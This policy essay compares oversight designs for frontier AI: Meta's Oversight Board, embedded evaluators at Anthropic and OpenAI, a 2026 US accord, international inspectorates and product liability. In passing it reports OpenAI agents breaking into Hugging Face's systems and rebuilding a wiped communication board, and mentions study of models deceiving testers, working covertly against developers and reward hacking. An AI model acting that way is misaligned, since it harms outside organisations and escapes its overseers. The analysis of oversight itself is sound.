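Meta's Oversight Board has the longest record of any external body that a technology company has created to overrule its own decisions. In 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, set up an irrevocable trust to fund the Board and committed an initial $130 million, which it cannot take back after a ruling it dislikes. The trust owns a separate company that pays the Board's members and employs its staff. Meta added $150 million in 2022. But the trust spends its money every year and Meta decides whether to add more, so the trust protects the Board's independence better in the short term than over a decade.

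Meta chose the Board's first four co-chairs and then picked the other founding members with them. Since then the Board has selected new members itself, and the trustees formally appoint them. Members can serve up to three three-year terms. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the Board's code of conduct but not for a decision about content. Meta also chose the first trustees, so it had a lot of influence at the start, but it has had less with each new group of members.

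Users can appeal to the Board when Meta removes a post or leaves one up, and Meta can also refer hard cases. Meta must follow the Board's ruling on a post unless doing so would break the law, but the Board's policy recommendations are not binding and Meta only has to respond to them publicly. In 2023, for example, the Board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened political opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts.

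The Board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, according to Yoshino and Lemos. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted roughly 75 per cent of the recommendations in whole or in part. This is a respectable record for advice that Meta is free to ignore, but a small change to a notice counts as much as a change to a major policy, and a board that wants a good adoption rate can recommend things the company is likely to accept.

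The Board has had less influence over Meta's larger decisions. In 2021 it complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming about cross-check, a programme that gave prominent users extra review before Meta enforced its rules against them. The public learned the programme's extent from documents leaked to The Wall Street Journal. In January 2025 Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful conduct. Three months later the Board criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily. The Board had no power to stop Meta from adopting the new rules, though it could still rule on posts that they allowed.

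### Applying the Board's model to alignment

Yoshino and Lemos want frontier developers to consider independent bodies that decide specific questions and publish reasoned opinions on whether the company has kept to its stated values. Such a body would need a standard that the company can't rewrite when it is inconvenient. The standard could be a charter or constitution that the company has committed to in advance, or international human rights law, which the Oversight Board uses. Yoshino and Lemos cite their colleague Suzanne Nossel's objection that Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models has no enforcement mechanism and does not recognise users' rights.

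They concede that content moderation differs from AI governance but think many of the same structural principles apply to both. They are probably right about funding, tenure and the duty to reply in public. A trust, for example, could pay alignment reviewers as easily as it pays people who review content moderation decisions.

The Oversight Board's casework is harder to transfer to AI alignment. Users bring disputed posts to the Board, and its members can read them. Nobody outside a developer will appeal about a model that is still in training, so an alignment board would need the power to open its own cases and inspect private records. Human rights law offers much guidance on threats and satire but very little on how much evidence of deception should stop a training run. Mistakes are also harder to reverse, because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights,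 whereas Meta can restore a post the day after a ruling.

Some alignment questions resemble cases that a board could rule on, such as whether a developer was right to class an incident as minor, or whether it broke its own safety policy by using a model internally. Published rulings would create precedents, which no frontier developer has now. A company could set up such a board quickly, but the board would need technical staff from the start and binding power over more than individual incidents.

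### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access close to an employee's, and reports what it finds but does not overrule anyone. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to staff. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will lead the work, which includes alignment assessments. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building this capacity over five years.

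Because Anthropic will pay Accenture, the evaluator has an obvious reason to please its client. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that the company acknowledged this problem and said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also said that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that it remains responsible for its models' safety.

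In October, Anthropic began giving METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, access close to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with the evaluator SecureBio and has held early discussions with Hugging Face, one of the companies that OpenAI's agents had broken into. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see that material and report their conclusions to the public.

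In November, METR published a report on how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own model development. The report raised concern that developers were close to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself, and some people in the field called for new regulation. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) cites the report as an example of outside evaluators informing the public. The report shows that METR was willing to publish awkward findings as well as reassuring ones, but one report doesn't settle whether Anthropic would tolerate a worse one.

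#### OpenAI's pilot

Altman promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI too, but the agreements that followed in November were narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations. The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the terms Mowshowitz (2026) collected in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

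| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | Sets its own priorities within that run |
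| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing it as intended) | Six weeks on site; reports to OpenAI and the public |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

The subjects are well chosen, since all four projects concern alignment and most cover models before release. Goodfire's project is the least like oversight. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work for OpenAI, which seems fair because the main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers.

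Safety researchers objected mostly to the limits on access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This requirement might deter engineers from raising safety complaints with Apollo.

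Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI had fired Korbak and two other safety employees by early October. Korbak may have a grievance over his dismissal, but he also saw firsthand how OpenAI treated outside investigators.

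OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can ask the company for a statement about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

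#### Who controls publication

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI asked for time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. A delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could use, but it is harder to defend if the assessor finds that a model deceives its testers when the company plans to release it next week.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

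If an engineer told Apollo that a manager had ignored an undocumented warning about a model, OpenAI could decline to confirm the story. Apollo's readers would then learn that something was missing, but not what. That is better than saying nothing or letting the developer approve the whole report. But the evidence most likely to be lost this way is about how people made decisions, which an outsider can't recover by testing the model.

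Kalkar and colleagues argue that tensions over publication already threaten the independence of these evaluations, and that outside evaluation still depends on the goodwill of a few companies. Both current arrangements support that view. Anthropic seems to have offered more than OpenAI, but it could withdraw METR's access just as it withdrew its promise to pause, and METR could do little except say so publicly.

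Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but he notes that OpenAI presented it as a way of meeting the September accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. If he is right, the accord let OpenAI replace Altman's stronger promise with a weaker one.

### The September 2026 accord

The accord's formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", though the White House also calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred term for AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed it with President Trump on 29 September, but Microsoft and Amazon did not.

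*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page text asking companies that train and deploy frontier models to establish four layers of control. The first layer consists of internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment and keep models from hacking into systems. The second is an internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls. The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that someone acts on the results.

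The accord sets out a sensible structure and explicitly covers alignment and training, which several bills in Congress handle less directly. Rugaber and colleagues observed that some of it describes what the companies already did or had promised to do. The accord does not define independence for the auditor or the committee. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes, so even directors with no other tie to the company depend on him for their seats.

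The accord contains no penalties. Trump said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), but the text gives no company the right to inspect another. The companies agreed only to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the year's hacking incidents. Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both called the accord a start, while Basu writes that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as if the job were done.

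Government officials now follow the companies' progress through a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Trump announced on 4 October that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would head it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, chairs it. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Clayton and the national cyber director also run its working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a defence official, is building a system for laboratories to report breaches and other incidents.

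The task force warned companies that "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" would not be tolerated. It discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the warning. The administration does have other leverage. It had already used export controls against two of Anthropic's models, and the Federal Trade Commission might be able to treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice. With either approach, companies would have little idea in advance of what counts as a breach, and a president could use both selectively.

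The original accord had no dates. In early December, after a meeting with the task force, the six companies agreed to several dates. Stan lists them from a White House statement.

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to check the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
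| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene independent directors, as a committee, to check compliance |

Deadlines make it easier for the public to notice when a company does nothing, which is most of what a voluntary accord can achieve. But each company must hire its auditor a month before it must have the minimum standards that the auditor will apply. A good auditor could use that month to criticise the draft standards, but a compliant one could help the company write standards it already meets. The board reviews are only an aim, and the task force's 120 days end on 12 February, less than two weeks after the boards are supposed to have met.

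## International oversight bodies

### What national oversight misses

The September accord covers six American companies. Even a strong federal statute would reach only developers that American courts can punish, and Chinese companies also build frontier models. No regulator can recall an open-weight model once people in other countries have downloaded it.

AI agents can also cross borders without anyone deciding that they should. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), in which the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced its study of the Hugging Face breach, warns that a local failure could spread across national boundaries. The panel suggests that collective security, a term diplomats normally use about war, may be coming to include AI safety.

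Governments also fear that restraint will help their rivals. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September but thinks the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An agreement to slow down together might address this fear, but Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that its political chances can depend on whether each side can check the other's compliance.

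International oversight of AI depends on fewer countries than the size of the UN might suggest. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites the UN panel's estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. A good American regulator could therefore oversee most frontier development alone, and an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the rest.

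### What an international body could do

An international body could assess the science, so that governments argue from the same facts. It could set common standards, so that a test result from Tokyo means the same in London. It could also inspect companies or countries to see whether they comply, or take control of the most dangerous work.

Ian Hogarth, who chairs Britain's AI Security Institute, has proposed an "Island model", discussed in Lawfare, in which a joint international laboratory would do the research on superintelligence. The United States made a similar proposal in 1946, when it offered to hand dangerous nuclear work to an international authority. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the authority was operating. A leading AI power would probably want to keep a similar advantage, and its rivals would object for the same reason.

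The table compares five less drastic designs. Only the UN panel and the network of national institutes exist.

| Design | Who appoints it | What it could examine | If a state refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Existing research | The panel reports anyway |
| Network of national AI institutes | Nobody; each government runs its own institute | Models that developers agree to share | The state stays out or leaves |
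| Certification of states | Presumably its member states | A country's AI rules and how it enforces them | Other states restrict trade with it |
| Inspectorate on nuclear lines | A board of member states | Data centres, chips and computing records | The board refers the case to a political body |
| OpenAI's US-led body | Not specified | Models' capabilities and risks | The state could lose access to the technology |

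### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a panel of 40 experts who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends the members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members can share a nationality or an employer, none can work for the UN, and all must keep disclosing conflicts of interest.

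More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated for the UN's scientific panel on AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the final list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. Two Americans serve on the panel, but the American delegate called it "a significant overreach" and objected to how the UN had chosen it.

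The AI panel is more independent of governments than the UN's climate panel, whose member states approve the summaries of its reports. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that developing countries wanted governments to have a small role in guiding the AI panel, while richer countries opposed any role. The richer countries were probably right to oppose it, because the climate panel takes six or seven years over each assessment, a pace that would be useless for AI. The AI panel's independence from industry is less secure, since four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

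The UN's scientific panel on AI has a mandate to synthesise existing research, but not to prescribe policy or cover military AI. It can't test models or demand companies' records. Its preliminary report, published on 1 July, described a dilemma for policymakers, who need evidence before they act but may find that clear evidence comes too late (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). According to Tanner and colleagues, the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026), Salvaggio objects that the report defines AI without mentioning the people who develop it. This is a fault in a document meant to guide regulators, who need to know whom to hold responsible.

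The more pointed brief of 21 September examined one company's failure and identified three conditions that had combined: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount from the brief that after OpenAI wiped a message board its agents had been using to communicate, the agents built another within days of evaluations restarting.

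Governments without an AI institute got an account of the incident from a source other than OpenAI, about two months after the company's audit. But the panel has no right to inspect OpenAI's logs, so it could presumably study only what the companies involved had disclosed. The Assembly can also end the panel's work at a review during the session that opens in September 2027.

### The network of national institutes

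Britain, the United States and several allies launched a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. The network has since replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science". Members test the same models and compare their methods, and in 2025 they did this with AI agents working in several languages. An international standard for alignment would need this work, because two laboratories can get different results from the same model if they set up the test differently.

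In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) count eleven members and class only Kenya and Singapore as part of the Global South. They put the institutes' average budget at $10 million and their typical staff at a few dozen. They also object that the institutes' mandates leave out AI systems already in use. This omission weakens oversight of alignment too, because an agent might behave well in a test but badly after months of real work.

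The network has no authority over its members, so it could do nothing when CAISI, the member from the country with the most frontier developers, stopped publishing its research. China is not a member, and in July a Chinese government research academy launched its own initiative for pooling tests of AI models. If the two groups develop incompatible tests, neither will easily accept the other's results.

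### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries. Each country would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would check whether that regulation met international standards. Other countries could then ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to export specialised chips to those countries.

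*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary written for GovAI, names the UN's civil aviation organisation as one of the models. In 2015 that organisation publicly flagged serious weaknesses in Thailand's supervision of its airlines. Japan and South Korea blocked some new Thai flights, and the United States later barred Thai airlines from starting new services. Thailand set up a new aviation regulator within months but took almost ten years to regain its American rating.

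Certification can push a government to build a better regulator without foreign inspectors entering private companies. It would work best against a small country that hoped to attract developers with lax rules. It would be much harder to use against the United States, which has no comprehensive federal AI statute and might fail certification today. A ban on goods containing American AI would cover a large share of the world's software, and few governments would impose it.

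### What a nuclear inspector counts

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. A board of 35 states governs it and appoints its director general, with the approval of the full membership. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 IAEA tools.

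The International Atomic Energy Agency relies mainly on an inventory, in which each nuclear plant lists the type, quantity, form and location of all its nuclear material. Inspectors start with the opening stock, add what arrived, and subtract what left and what remains. Anything missing is called "material unaccounted for". The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. A plant that handled eight tonnes of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1 per cent could lose track of 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. The agency therefore also uses cameras, seals and surprise visits.

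Krawec's counterpart is a confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre, including chips, memory and cooling systems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also starts from chips, and uses limits on training computation as a proxy for danger. According to the paper, an international body would ideally approve a developer's safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe), but the science is too undeveloped for that.

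Counting chips would not be enough. Take the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence. It can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in several American proposals, would then need

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days,

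or about 29,000 chips for 100 days. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips supplies 36.5 million chip-days a year. An operator could hide a whole run by misdescribing 8 per cent of its computing, even if every chip was where the inventory placed it. Inspectors would need records of what the chips had been doing, which companies guard much more closely.

Krawec rates hardware inventories as hard to introduce because no body has the power to demand them. Voluntary reports from developers would be easier, and a public database of news, patents and chip shipments would be easiest, since researchers could build it without any government's consent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* similarly distinguishes methods that need a suspected state's approval from those that need little or no access. Even a state that refused inspection would find it hard to hide a large data centre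 from satellites.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Inspectors can learn most of what they need to know about the danger of a plutonium store by measuring how much it holds, but they cannot learn a model's aims by counting the chips in a data centre, because the same chips could train an honest model or a deceptive one. An international inspectorate could enforce a limit on the size of training runs, which would be valuable if countries had agreed to slow down. To judge alignment, its inspectors would need access to the model, the tests and the logs. OpenAI has been reluctant to show its internal messages even to assessors it chose itself, and would presumably be more reluctant to show them to officials from a rival country.

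Models are also easier to move than plutonium. A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft.

AI could also change too quickly for inspectors to keep up. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of bomb-ready plutonium within about a month. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage says an important change in AI could conceivably take hours or minutes, though the most dangerous activities might take months. He suggests that AI auditors could help inspectors keep up. That might work, but someone would also have to check that the auditors were aligned.

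The most serious difficulty is deciding whom to inspect. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, but the five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, accept them only voluntarily. An AI inspectorate would have to begin with the United States and China. *Who watches the watchers*, which draws on 128 arms-control agreements, warns that an "IAEA for AI" could repeat the treaty's imbalance by placing the burden of compliance on poorer countries without giving them authority.

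The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on medium-range missiles is probably a better precedent, because both sides accepted the same limits and inspected each other. For thirteen years, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors lived beside one in Utah. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of violating it.

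No inspectorate can force its way into a country. The IAEA's board can report a state to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto. The board reported Syria in 2011 over a suspected secret reactor, and the Council took no action. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. If an AI inspectorate used the same procedure, the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, could each veto action against themselves.

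Having no inspectors can be worse than having them expelled. When North Korea expelled inspectors, other governments at least had a warning. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recounts that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process, and that a secret Soviet weapons programme went undetected until defectors exposed it.

### OpenAI's proposal

On 13 May 2026, shortly before President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would support a US-led global AI governance body that included China. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that Lehane compared the proposed body to the IAEA. Connecting CAISI with other countries' AI institutes could be one way to build it. White House officials had earlier indicated that they would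 reject global AI governance.

By the G7 summit in June, Lehane was instead describing a forum in which "the different democratic countries" could work toward standards, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). He hoped the standards would help those countries keep their access to frontier models. The Trump administration had just cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators but cannot compel them.

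In July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a US-led forum of government representatives and independent experts that would set standards and analyse models' risks. It would also make the technology available to countries and companies that followed the rules (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Altman again cited the IAEA. It is unclear whether China would still be a member.

Access to American models would give countries without their own a strong incentive to join the forum, but it would do less to attract China. It would also make the forum a way for OpenAI to sell to member countries. OpenAI has not specified who would appoint the experts or whether they could inspect a developer that objected. Building the body around CAISI would make it dependent on the US commerce secretary.

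### What governments have agreed and refused

All 193 UN members took part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day meeting in Geneva in July. The next will be in New York in May 2027. In the consultations beforehand, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Tanner and colleagues also report that 29 countries signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. It has no Western members, and participants in a discussion they summarise saw few clear commitments in it. The United States has its own coalition, Pax Silica, but its main purpose is to secure supplies of chips and minerals.

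The United States and China have each agreed to more in talks with the other than through the UN. At a summit in Washington in September, Xi said that AI must remain "always under human control", while Trump wrote that he wanted to keep it "exactly where it is" (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)). They still agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

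When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to Bessent. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this will work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on safety, but the term "minimum guardrails" is vague. Days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

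Neither country has agreed to let international inspectors examine its developers. The American delegate told the General Assembly in February that "we will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. They could make the incident channel more useful by agreeing that each government must report any case in which an AI agent breaks into another organisation's systems, as OpenAI's agents did. This would not require inspectors, but each government would have to hear about such cases from its own developers, and no federal law yet requires American companies to report them.

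## The case against creating a new body

In March 2026 the White House urged Congress not to "create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". Its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would rely on existing regulators that know particular industries and on industry-led standards. R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* endorses that position. When the AI laboratories' leaders called for a slowdown in September, House Speaker Mike Johnson replied that the companies, not Congress, were responsible for making AI safe, according to Saunders's *AIPolitics 29* (2026).

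### What sceptics expect a new body to do

David Sacks, the White House's AI czar until March, expects the largest companies to capture a new regulator. In November Dario Amodei proposed compulsory testing and a government power to block models. Sacks called this "regulatory capture", arguing that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and the makers of small custom models cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take a fifth of the revenue of a company earning $50 million, and about 0.015 per cent of Anthropic's. In March Sacks conceded that Anthropic's motives might be ideological, but thought its proposals would still create a moat that new entrants could not cross (MRC Free Speech America, 2026).

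The US Civil Aeronautics Board is a good example of what Sacks fears. From 1938 to 1978 it decided which airlines could fly between states, and it admitted no new major carriers in that time, despite dozens of applications. But the board controlled routes and fares, while a separate agency handled safety. Its record is an argument against letting an AI regulator decide who may enter the business, and a weaker argument against inspections.

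Amodei replies that Anthropic favours rules that exempt smaller companies or less capable models. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) quotes him as trying "very hard" to slow the frontier companies while helping their smaller competitors. Who is exempt depends on where the threshold is set. In October Sacks attacked a draft bill from Anthropic that treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as frontier models, and said it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (*Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 24/7 Wall St., 2026). He has a point about the threshold. A training run of that size would take a single Nvidia H200 chip about 290,000 days. At a rental price of $3 an hour, that is roughly $20 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this problem by reserving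 its expensive duties for companies with high revenue and high AI spending.

Some people who want more regulation also worry about capture. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) supports regulation but would not leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the laboratories' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The Trump administration called the same request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Size thresholds do nothing about this kind of capture, in which a few companies with most of the expertise persuade a regulator to adopt their views.

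Sacks also objects that a "DMV for AI", named after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, would leave models waiting for approval while China accepted no such constraint. Kahn replies that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them, and that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. Labelling rules don't delay the training of a frontier model, so the point about China is weak. Car regulation is a better reply, because American carmakers certify for themselves that a new car model meets federal safety standards, and the government can test it later and order a recall. Safety regulation therefore doesn't have to make products wait for approval.

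The objection most relevant to alignment is that setting standards now would be premature. In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, Wallsten (2026) points out that different communities use "AI safety" in at least four senses, and argues that nobody yet has the concepts to regulate AI development well. Early rules could push the industry in a bad direction, which would become harder to reverse as investment and talent followed. Wallsten would first endow an independent research institute, with about fourteen scholars and $12 million a year, to spend a decade or more working out what to govern and how.

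Finally, officials could use a new body against companies they dislike. The White House framework itself asks Congress to stop the government from coercing AI providers for partisan or ideological ends. Three months later, the White House imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models. That weakens its credibility on this point, but it is also a reason to worry about how officials might use broader powers.

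### How liability would handle an alignment failure

Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* quotes Sacks telling Anthropic and OpenAI in September to slow down if they wanted to, and to stop asking for an approval process that "supersedes product liability". The courts that enforce product liability already exist, are independent of the president and can order a company to hand over its records. They have better access and more political independence than most of the proposed overseers.

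If Hugging Face sued OpenAI over the July break-in, it would probably claim negligence. It would argue that OpenAI owed outsiders reasonable care when testing agents capable of hacking, that OpenAI's network restrictions fell short of that, and that the failure caused Hugging Face's losses. Hugging Face would not have to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack, or explain why the agents behaved as they did. Before trial, OpenAI would have to produce the relevant logs and internal messages, including material it has been reluctant to show the assessors it invited.

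Hugging Face might still recover little. Strict product liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, normally covers products that a company has put on the market, and OpenAI was testing these agents rather than selling them. American courts also often refuse negligence damages for purely financial losses.

The EU will soon make some claims easier. From 9 December 2026, its product liability rules will treat standalone software as a product (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Courts will be able to presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Only individuals can claim under these rules, so they would not help Hugging Face. Constantin presents this as Europe making the choice Sacks wants, but the EU has also kept its AI Office, so it is using both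 liability and a regulator.

Liability prevents harm by making a developer expect to pay for it. The developer's expected payment is roughly

p × q × min(D, A),

where p is the probability of an accident, q is the probability that the victims can prove their case, D is the damage and A is the most the developer can pay. Society's expected loss is p × D. The two match only when victims can nearly always prove the cause and the developer can pay for all the damage.

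A safeguard that cost $50 million a year and cut the annual chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point would prevent $100 million of expected damage a year, so it would be worth buying. But if victims could prove the cause in only a quarter of such accidents, the safeguard would save the developer only $25 million a year in expected payments, and the developer would lose money by buying it.

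Alignment failures could often be that hard to prove. A model might leave subtle security flaws in code it writes for thousands of companies. A customer whose system was breached two years later may never suspect the model, and one who did would have to show that the flaw came from the model rather than a programmer, that criminals used that flaw, and that the developer should have caught the behaviour.

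Liability can't fully deter the worst accidents, because the damages could exceed what a developer can pay. US agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they assess safety rules. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, so at that rate damages for about 74,000 deaths would equal the company's entire value, and much of that value would disappear before any victim reached court. A developer that couldn't pay for a disaster of that size would pay no more for one ten times larger, so liability gives it no further reason to prevent the larger one.

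Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes a partial remedy that would let juries in smaller cases award punitive damages in proportion to the uninsurable catastrophe the developer's conduct had risked. The Hugging Face break-in looks like the sort of case he has in mind. But a jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen, which is at least as hard as any task that critics say a regulator could not do.

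The White House framework would also weaken the remedy Sacks relies on. It says states should not penalise developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models, and most American liability law is state law. Alignment claims might survive where an agent misbehaves without a third party using it unlawfully, but they would be harder to sustain where a criminal used a badly aligned model.

### Insurance and the other substitutes

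An insurer could do some of a regulator's work by inspecting developers and charging them more if their safeguards are weak, as boiler insurers have done since the nineteenth century. Boilers burst often enough for insurers to base prices on past losses, but there is almost no record of severe alignment failures. One faulty model could also lead to claims from thousands of customers at once. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies.

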